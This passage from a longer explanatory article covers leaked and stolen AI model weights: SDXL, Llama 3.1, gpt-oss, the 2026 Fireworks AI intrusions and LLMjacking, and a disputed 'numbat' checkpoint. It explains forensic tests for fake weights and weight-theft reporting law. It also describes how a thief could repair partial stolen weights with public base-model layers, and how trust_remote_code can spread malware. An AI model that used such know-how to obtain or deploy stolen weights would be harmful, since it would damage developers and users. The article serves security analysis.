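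At 16 bits each, 405 billion parameters take 810 GB, so the download was about the right size for one copy of the real model. Meta released both a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, and the download can have contained only one of them.

The model was also too big for most people to use before its official release. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, 820 GB takes about 18 hours to download, so many who started the download would have finished around the time Meta put the official files online. Running the model at 16 bits requires at least eleven graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each. Even at 5 bits per weight it takes about 253 GB, and somebody first had to make that smaller copy.

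#### The benchmark tables

More people saw the leaked test results, which needed no download. Gülen (2024) reported in *Meta AI’s Llama 3.1 405B surprisingly beats GPT-4o* that scores for the 8B, 70B and 405B models had appeared on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models at home. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model at the time, and a freely available model that beat it would have been the first to do so.

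*What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, an article by NewBeeNLP, reported that the 405B model did better than GPT-4o on some tasks and worse on others. It also reported that a GitHub repository connected with the leak had already disappeared.

Meta's own claim was closer to this mixed picture. In its release text, reposted in *Meta has released and open-sourced Llama 3.1 in three different sizes*, Meta described the model as "competitive with" GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on more than 150 benchmark datasets and on comparisons by human judges. The leaked tables covered far fewer tests and included no human comparisons. Readers who looked past the headlines could still get a roughly correct idea of the model's standing from the tables a day early.

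People could have learned little from the leaked weights that Meta did not publish the next day. The paper that accompanied the release describes an ordinary transformer, not a mixture of experts, with 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Anyone with the leaked files could have found these numbers in them. The paper also reports that Meta trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens and explains how Meta selected them, neither of which could have been learned from the files.

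Meta is not known to have commented on this leak. It had little reason to, because within a day anyone who accepted the licence could download the same model from Meta.

### gpt-oss, August 2025

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the first language models whose weights it had published since GPT-2 in 2019. People had already been discussing their design for days. Daws (2025), in *Leak suggests OpenAIs open-source AI model release is imminent*, reported the leak on 1 August. The full article, which survives in TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent*, describes screenshots of several repositories whose names included "gpt-oss-120b" and "gpt-oss-20b". The owners had since deleted the repositories, but OpenAI staff were among the accounts' users.

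A configuration file for the larger model also leaked, revealing its architecture, but there is no good evidence that anyone copied the weights. The reports before 5 August mention only the screenshots and the configuration file, and no early copy of the model is known to have circulated. Someone could have copied the weights if the repositories contained them and stayed visible for long enough. The larger model is about 65 GB, which would have taken five minutes to download at the speed Shawn Presser got from Meta's servers in 2023.

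It is easy to believe that the leak was an accident. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) names 14 platforms and software projects, including Hugging Face and llama.cpp, and four chip makers that the company worked with before the launch. These partners needed the architecture in advance so that the models would run on the first day, and each additional partner made a slip more likely. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, one commenter called the leak "accidentally on purpose" and another thought ineptitude was a sufficient explanation, according to a copy of the discussion on frontpage.

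#### The leaked configuration

The leaked file described a mixture of experts, the same kind of model as Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. In each layer, a small router scores the alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, for every token and uses only the few with the highest scores, so the model can store a great deal without doing all the calculations for every word. (Stability AI also used the word "experts" for SDXL, but there it meant two complete models that take turns.)

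OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes it possible to check what people had read or guessed.

| Detail | Before the release | Official model card |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the larger model | About 120 billion parameters | 116.8 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 36 |
| Experts in each layer | 128 | 128 |
| Experts used per token | 4 | 4 |
| Vocabulary | Very large | 201,088 tokens |
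| Attention | Sliding window | 128-token window in every other layer |
| Number format | FP4 | MXFP4 for the experts |
| Design of the smaller model | No experts, according to a commenter | 24 layers with 32 experts each, 4 used per token |

The main leaked figures were all correct. OpenAI used the leak to advertise the model. In an example in its announcement, a user tells gpt-oss-120b that details about it have leaked and asks how many experts it has per layer. The model searches the web, calling its browsing tool at least 28 times, until it finds an article that lists 36 layers and 128 experts, 4 of them active.

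People could also have worked out the number of active parameters from these numbers. The model card attributes 114.71 billion parameters to the experts and their routers. Each token uses 4 of the 128 experts, or about 3.6 billion of those parameters. Adding 0.96 billion for attention and 0.58 billion for predicting the next token gives 5.1 billion, the number of active parameters OpenAI reports. Such a large model runs fairly quickly because this number is low.

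The 114.71 billion weights are split among 36 layers of 128 experts each, which gives each expert 24.9 million. An expert of this type has three matrices, and the model's width is 2,880, so it must have about 2,880 hidden units (24.9 million ÷ 3 ÷ 2,880). The model card doesn't state this number, but anyone can confirm it from the published weights.

#### Mistakes before and after the release

The errors came from how people interpreted the file. One Hacker News commenter said the 20B model was "dense", meaning that it had no separate experts, and another returned after the release to correct this. TAO Daily's article compared the design to a board of 128 advisers, from which the system picks the best four for each query. In fact, each of the 36 layers has its own 128 experts, 4,608 in all, and the model chooses four in every layer for every token.

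The number format was nearly right. In *Bluesky Thread*, posted on the day of the release, Kellogg (2025) noted that OpenAI had trained the model to work in 4 bits, though in MXFP4 rather than FP4, and wondered whether the leak had been real after all. FP4 stores each number in 4 bits. MXFP4 adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 numbers, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. At that rate the experts take 60.9 GB. The other 2.1 billion parameters add 4.2 GB at 16 bits, for a total of 65.2 GB, close to the file size of 65.3 GB (60.8 GiB) given in the model card.

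Some of the reporting after the launch was less accurate than the leak. Fortune (2025) wrote that the models used 12 active experts out of 64, which matches neither model. The model card describes how the router works, although Fortune wrote that it did not and considered the router's design a crucial trade secret. The router multiplies a token's list of numbers by a matrix to get one score per expert, keeps the four highest scores and turns them into proportions. If the four scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the experts' outputs count for 53%, 20%, 20% and 7% of the result. The configuration had shown only that the model used four experts, which was also consistent with other ways of combining them.

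Fortune had better support for its broader point that OpenAI had avoided giving away what made its best commercial models good. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the magazine that Meta and Mistral had likewise kept proprietary methods out of their open models. In the model card, OpenAI credits nearly every part of the architecture to earlier published work, including its work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. A rival who saw the configuration on 1 August would have learned which known parts OpenAI had chosen but found few new ideas.

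Most of the new information in the model card could not have come from the configuration. OpenAI reported that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, that the training text ended in June 2024, and that it had reused a filter from GPT-4o to remove dangerous biological and chemical material. It described the training text only as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, so readers learned little more about the text's contents from the card than from the leak.

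### The value of a head start

| Model | What got out | Time before release | What changed or proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL 0.9 | Weights and configuration | About three weeks | Version 1.0 had new weights |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Weights; benchmark scores | About a day | Headlines that it beat GPT-4o were too simple |
| gpt-oss | Configuration | Four days | The smaller model did have experts; the format was MXFP4 |

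Outsiders gained the most from the SDXL 0.9 leak, because they had three weeks with a model that could run on a gaming computer. But they learned the most about architecture from the gpt-oss leak, which may not have included any weights, because OpenAI had said almost nothing about the design beforehand. Stability AI had already described SDXL, and Llama 3.1 405B was a larger version of a familiar model.

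In all three cases the technical details in the files were reliable, as expected for a model close to release. By then the developer has settled the architecture, and partners are already writing software for it. Weights and test scores are less settled, because a developer can keep training until the last moment, as Stability AI did, and scores depend on how someone runs the test.

The best argument for taking such leaks seriously is that the developer can no longer decide against release. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become. An internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in either field, and OpenAI says these findings informed its decision to release the weights. If the weights had leaked before the tests were finished, OpenAI could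 not have withheld them even if the results had been worse.

This argument is weaker for a leak in the last few days before release, because by then the developer has normally finished its tests and made its decision. The short time left is probably also the main reason developers seldom pursue such leaks. A lawsuit or a search for the culprit would last far longer than the secret, and even a disputed takedown notice would have outlasted the few days before Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss became public. OpenAI released its models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and sell them, so it had nothing left to protect after 5 August.

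Stability AI had more reason to act, because its planned release was still weeks away and it had promised the weights only to researchers, under a licence that banned commercial use. But its only known action was to have copies removed from Hugging Face. Early leaks also bring publicity. AI News, a newsletter that summarizes online discussions, called gpt-oss "the most (unintentionally) leaked launch" in *They put the Open back in OpenAI!* (2025). Within hours of its release, gpt-oss was the most popular model on Hugging Face.

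## Autumn 2026: a breach at a hosting company and a disputed Anthropic checkpoint

The developers of SDXL, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss soon published the real files, which settled most questions about those leaks. Two cases from autumn 2026 are still open. In October someone broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, and accessed weights belonging to some of its customers. Those weights are not known to have appeared in public. Around 1 November, an anonymous Hugging Face user began uploading several terabytes of files named "numbat". The uploader described them as a checkpoint of Anthropic's next model, but nothing else connects them with Anthropic.

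### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks sells access to open-weight models and has more than 10,000 customers. It also trains and tests models for them, so it holds passwords, datasets and weights that belong to other companies. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) assembles a timeline from the company's two bulletins and its customers' notices. The version below adds a few dates from other reports.

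| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers that someone is misusing its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder uses a vendor's credentials to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin |
| 23 October | A cloud company that hosts Fireworks' research machines has a security incident |
| 24 October | An intruder goes through that company to reach the machines and runs a program on them |
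| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion, a maker of workplace software, that intruders accessed some of its data |
| 9 November | Fireworks discloses that intruders reached some customers' datasets and incomplete models |

In the first intrusion, the stolen credentials gave access to the settings of customers' evaluation jobs, where some customers had stored passwords for other services. Fireworks wrote in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. It revised this statement after the security firm Palo Alto Networks investigated. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks said in its second bulletin that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts.

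The second intrusion may have exposed weights too, since development machines are a likely place to find unfinished models. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (republished by Claims Journal) that the intrusion involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected it on the day it happened and saw no further successful attack on its customer-facing systems after 25 October. Fireworks has not explained how the intruders got its credentials.

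The intruders were probably not looking for weights. Fireworks linked the attack to a financially motivated group that steals access to hosted models and resells it, a practice known as "LLMjacking". Google's security researchers had seen such thieves run up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Stolen logins are easier to sell than weights, because a buyer needs hardware and some skill to use weights.

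### Whose weights were involved

Fireworks did not name the customers whose models the intruders reached, and none of the three best-known victims reported losing weights.

Uber lost driver's licence data. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) lists transcripts of chats with its AI assistant. Notion had also used Fireworks to run open-weight models, but a thief would gain nothing by stealing an unmodified copy of a model anyone can download.

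Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used Fireworks to train models as well as run them. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that it had issued to Fireworks. The intruder used the key to copy records of coding sessions that Cursor had shared for training. A few records contained passwords, which the intruder used to get into some of Cursor's office software and, from there, to reach archived source code and customer support data. Cursor doesn't list weights among the things taken or among those it says were unaffected.

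The owners may be smaller companies that had no reason to publish a notice. Most of their models were probably fine-tunes of open-weight models, since those are what Fireworks works with. If so, the thief got little new architecture, but did get what made each model valuable to its owner, such as what it had learned from private documents.

Miqu leaked from a customer that held the developer's weights, whereas Fireworks held developers' weights as their supplier. Notion and Cursor have stopped using Fireworks, and Notion deleted its data there.

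### What an incomplete model is good for

Fireworks did not define "incomplete", which could mean either that some of the files were missing or that training had not finished.

A checkpoint from late in training is a complete set of files that can be run, and it performs nearly as well as the final model. It might lack only the last round of instruction training. The Stanford group added such training to LLaMA cheaply, and a thief could do the same with a stolen checkpoint.

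Missing files matter more, though how much depends on which files are missing. The width of the network and the shapes of its matrices can usually be worked out from even one part of a large model. The small index that comes with the weights lists every tensor by name, including those in the missing parts, so the number of layers can be counted from it.

A thief who has only part of a fine-tuned model can often repair it with layers from the public base model, because fine-tuning normally changes each layer only slightly. If the thief has 60 of the 80 layers, for example, the other 20 can come from the base model, and the result would behave like a partly fine-tuned model.

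A model trained from scratch has no public version that could supply the missing layers, and without a quarter of its layers it would probably produce nonsense. More training may repair a smaller gap, as it did when Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B, but a thief can't choose which layers are missing, as Meta could.

### What the numbat uploader claimed

The numbat files appeared about a week after the second Fireworks intrusion, but no known evidence links the two. On the *numbat* description page, burner22 says the files are a checkpoint from "Anthropic's next Mythos-class training run" (Mythos is the name of Anthropic's most powerful models). When asked how they got it, burner22 answered only that they could not say more.

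| Subject | Claim |
|---|---|
| Parameters | About 14 trillion |
| Layers | 114 |
| Experts | 1,224, with 48 chosen for each token, plus one that every token uses |
| Vocabulary | 131,072 tokens |
| Number format | NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia |
| Files | 772 weight files, 7,720,300,817,720 bytes in total |
| Progress | Step 1,830,000 of about 1,960,000 |

If the last row is right, the run was 93% complete. The model would be about 35 times the size of Llama 3.1 405B, though each token would use only about 4% of the experts.

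#### The size of the files

NVFP4 stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight. At that rate, 7.72 TB holds 7.72 trillion × 8 ÷ 4.5 = 13.7 trillion weights, close to the 14 trillion claimed. The match is not evidence that the model is real, because burner22 chose both numbers and could easily have calculated the file size to fit the claim.

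Hugging Face's counter showed 6.8 trillion parameters, which may be consistent with a total of 13.7 trillion. The site multiplies the dimensions listed at the start of each file and never reads the weights themselves, according to *leviathan-19t*, an upload made to demonstrate this. Programs usually pack two 4-bit weights into each byte, and the listed dimensions then count each pair as one entry. A 4-bit model with 13.7 trillion parameters packed this way would therefore show up as about 6.9 trillion.

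That explanation is not quite complete, because the site's total should have been 7.7 trillion if it also counted the scaling factors, which would number about 0.86 trillion. The site may leave them out. Some files may also have been missing when it counted, since burner22 was still telling visitors to be patient while the rest uploaded. The lower count is therefore not evidence of a forgery.

A huge model can also require very little data to upload. *leviathan-19t* has 19 trillion parameters, all zero. It takes up 9.5 TB of its owner's storage allowance, but uploading it took only a few hundred kilobytes, because Hugging Face's system transfers identical blocks of data only once. Random numbers can't be shortened this way, so a forger who wanted 7.72 TB of them would have to send them all, which takes about 17 hours at one gigabit per second.

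#### The reasons to believe it

The page's section "Why believe this?" begins with the name. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in an update of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), this exposed the tool's design and unreleased features. burner22 quotes a comment from that code, "Remove this section when we launch numbat."

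If the quotation is accurate, Anthropic did use the name, but anyone who had read the leaked code in the seven months before the upload could have used it too. The comment also counts slightly against the story, because a programmer who writes a reminder about a launch usually expects one fairly soon, and this model had supposedly not finished the first stage of its training by late October.

burner22 also argued that the architecture is what people would expect of Anthropic's next model. It combines two kinds of attention, Gated DeltaNet and multi-head latent attention, with a mixture of experts. Researchers outside Anthropic had already published all of these methods, and Chinese developers had used them in open-weight models. Anthropic does not publish its architectures, so outsiders have nothing to compare the design with, and a forger would naturally pick fashionable parts.

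burner22's remaining arguments are that every block of weights decodes correctly, the file sizes match the index, and the accompanying program has a place for every tensor. Random numbers saved with ordinary software would also pass all of these checks.

Rounding a single block of 16 weights shows why. In NVFP4, each weight must be plus or minus 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 times the block's scaling factor. (A real file also has one more scaling factor for the whole tensor.) If the largest weight in the block is 0.036, the program sets the block's factor to 0.006, so that weight becomes 6. A weight of 0.013 is 2.17 times the factor, which rounds to 2, so the file stores the code for 2. Decoding gives 0.012, and encoding 0.012 gives the code for 2 again. The procedure is the same whether 0.013 came from months of training or from a random-number generator.

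burner22 wrote on the page that the checkpoint is in a 4-bit format because Anthropic's evaluation team compresses each checkpoint to run on about 85 Trainium2 chips. The number of chips is about right, since 7.72 TB divided among 85 chips is 91 GB each and a Trainium2 has 96 GB. But the format is odd, because Nvidia designed NVFP4 for its own chips and Amazon's Trainium2 has no built-in 4-bit arithmetic. Software could unpack the weights before each calculation, so the story is possible, but an 8-bit format would have been more natural.

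### How to tell trained weights from random ones

Several tests could show whether numbat's weights are random. The easiest uses only the matrix that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Related tokens such as "dog" and "dogs" have similar lists in a trained model but not in a random one. If each list has 8,192 numbers, the cosine similarity of two random lists is typically about 0.01 (1/√8,192), so a similarity of 0.5 between "dog" and "dogs" would be overwhelming evidence of training. A forger could still copy this one matrix from a public model and fill the rest with noise.

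A second test checks whether the weights came from a random-number generator. This kind of program turns a starting number, called a seed, into a long sequence that only looks random, and the same program and seed always produce the same sequence. Many programmers use a simple seed such as 0 or 42. An investigator can generate the opening numbers for millions of seeds, round them to 4 bits and compare them with the file. Two unrelated sequences would agree on any one rounded weight perhaps one time in ten, so 30 matches in a row would happen by chance about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A match would prove that the weights are fake, but the lack of one would prove little, because the forger might have used an unpredictable seed or a different program.

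The third test uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its independent directions. For a large matrix of independent random numbers with *m* rows, *n* columns and a standard deviation of σ, almost all the singular values lie between

σ|√*m* − √*n*| and σ(√*m* + √*n*).

A random 11,008 by 4,096 matrix with σ = 0.02 has singular values from 0.82 to 3.38. LLaMA 7B's feed-forward matrices have this shape. Training adds patterns that run across the whole matrix and produce singular values well above the upper limit. A pattern with a singular value of 10 would stand out, although it changes a typical weight by only about 0.0015, far too little to notice among random values of around 0.02. Rounding to 4 bits adds noise but doesn't remove such a pattern.

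A determined forger could add artificial patterns to random numbers, so the best test is whether the model can predict text. Loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gives each of the 131,072 tokens the same probability has a loss of ln(131,072), or 11.8. Random weights would have about that loss or higher. LLaMA 7B's perplexity of 5.91 corresponds to a loss of 1.8. The two losses are not strictly comparable, because the models split text into different tokens, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

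A tester can measure numbat's loss with one 80 GB graphics card, although holding the whole model in memory would take 97 of them. The average layer is 68 GB, so the card can load the first layer, run a few thousand tokens of text through it, save the results, and go on to the next layer. This is far too slow for a conversation. burner22 also posted about the last 400 steps of what was supposedly the training log. Making weights that reproduce the losses in a log is much harder than inventing the log.

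Even a good score would show only that somebody had trained the model. A forger might have hidden a small public model inside the large one, for example by copying the same expert 1,224 times. A search for repeated blocks would expose the copying, and the lineage tests that linked Miqu to Llama 2 would probably identify the source. A tester could also compare the tokenizer's token counts with Claude's, which Anthropic lets customers check. A match across many texts would be a good clue, but a mismatch would mean less because Anthropic might have changed its tokenizer for the new model.

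If numbat predicted text very well and matched no public model, its origin would be a serious question, because few companies could afford to train a model that large.

### The response to numbat

In early November the page showed 68 likes, 14 discussions and 5,846 downloads. Very few of the downloads can have been complete copies, because that many copies would have totaled about 45,000 TB. Most visitors probably fetched only the configuration or a single file.

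No outside test is known to have confirmed the story, and neither Anthropic nor Hugging Face is known to have commented. Anthropic's silence is consistent with either a real leak or a fake. It might avoid issuing a public takedown notice for a real leak because the notice would confirm that the file was genuine, and it could ignore a file it knew was fake. Until someone publishes a test result, numbat is best treated as an unverified file with a name taken from elsewhere.

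Running numbat also carries a more immediate risk. The safetensors weight files can't run code, but the model needs its own Python program. The page suggests loading it with an option called "trust_remote_code", which lets that program run on the user's computer with access to whatever the user can access. There is no evidence that burner22's program does anything harmful. But a supposed leak of a famous company's best model could be an effective way to spread malware, because people who want to try it have a motive to ignore the warnings.

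Only days earlier, on 29 October, the intruder who had reached Cursor's systems had used Anthropic's name in the same way, placing a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. According to Cursor, the copy was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Of the tests for signs of training in numbat's weights, only the prediction test requires burner22's program, and a tester can run it on a machine with no network connection and no private files.

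### The duty to report escaped weights

Three sets of rules now deal with stolen or leaked weights, and they differ mainly in whether they require reports of the theft itself or only of the resulting harm.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Theft of weights, or unauthorized access to them, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights.

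New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53 because it covered any theft or accidental release of weights that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had happened yet. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill in exchange for amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

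The European Union is stricter. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice promise an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, such as the theft of its weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral signed the code, and Meta refused.

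Most of the earlier leaked models would have been too small to be covered by any of the three. Training compute is usually estimated at six calculations per parameter per token. For the largest LLaMA model, that gives 6 × 65.2 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5 × 10²³, which is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. The image models were smaller still. Miqu would have reached the EU threshold only if Mistral had trained it on more than 20 trillion tokens, which seems very unlikely for a young company with ten weeks to do it.

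Llama 3.1 405B is the exception. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the EU's threshold but below those of California and New York. Meta published the model a day after the leak, so the weights would already have been legally available by the time a five-day report was due.

numbat would be a different matter if it were genuine. Each token would use roughly 0.55 trillion parameters, so the run would pass 10²⁶ calculations after about 30 trillion tokens. At step 1,830,000 that takes only about 17 million tokens per step, which is plausible for a model of this size. Anthropic would then have owed the EU a report within five days of learning of the theft, but would have owed California nothing without an injury. Such reports normally stay confidential, so outsiders can't treat the absence of a public one as evidence that the file is fake.

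Fireworks falls outside these rules for another reason. They require a model's developer to report, and a hosting company is usually not the developer. A customer's fine-tune of an open-weight model would also rarely come near the thresholds. Uber, by contrast, had lost driver's licence data, which ordinary privacy laws cover, and it filed notices with state attorneys general on 10 November. The customers whose incomplete models the intruders reached had no similar duty to tell the public about weights, which may be why they have not been publicly identified.
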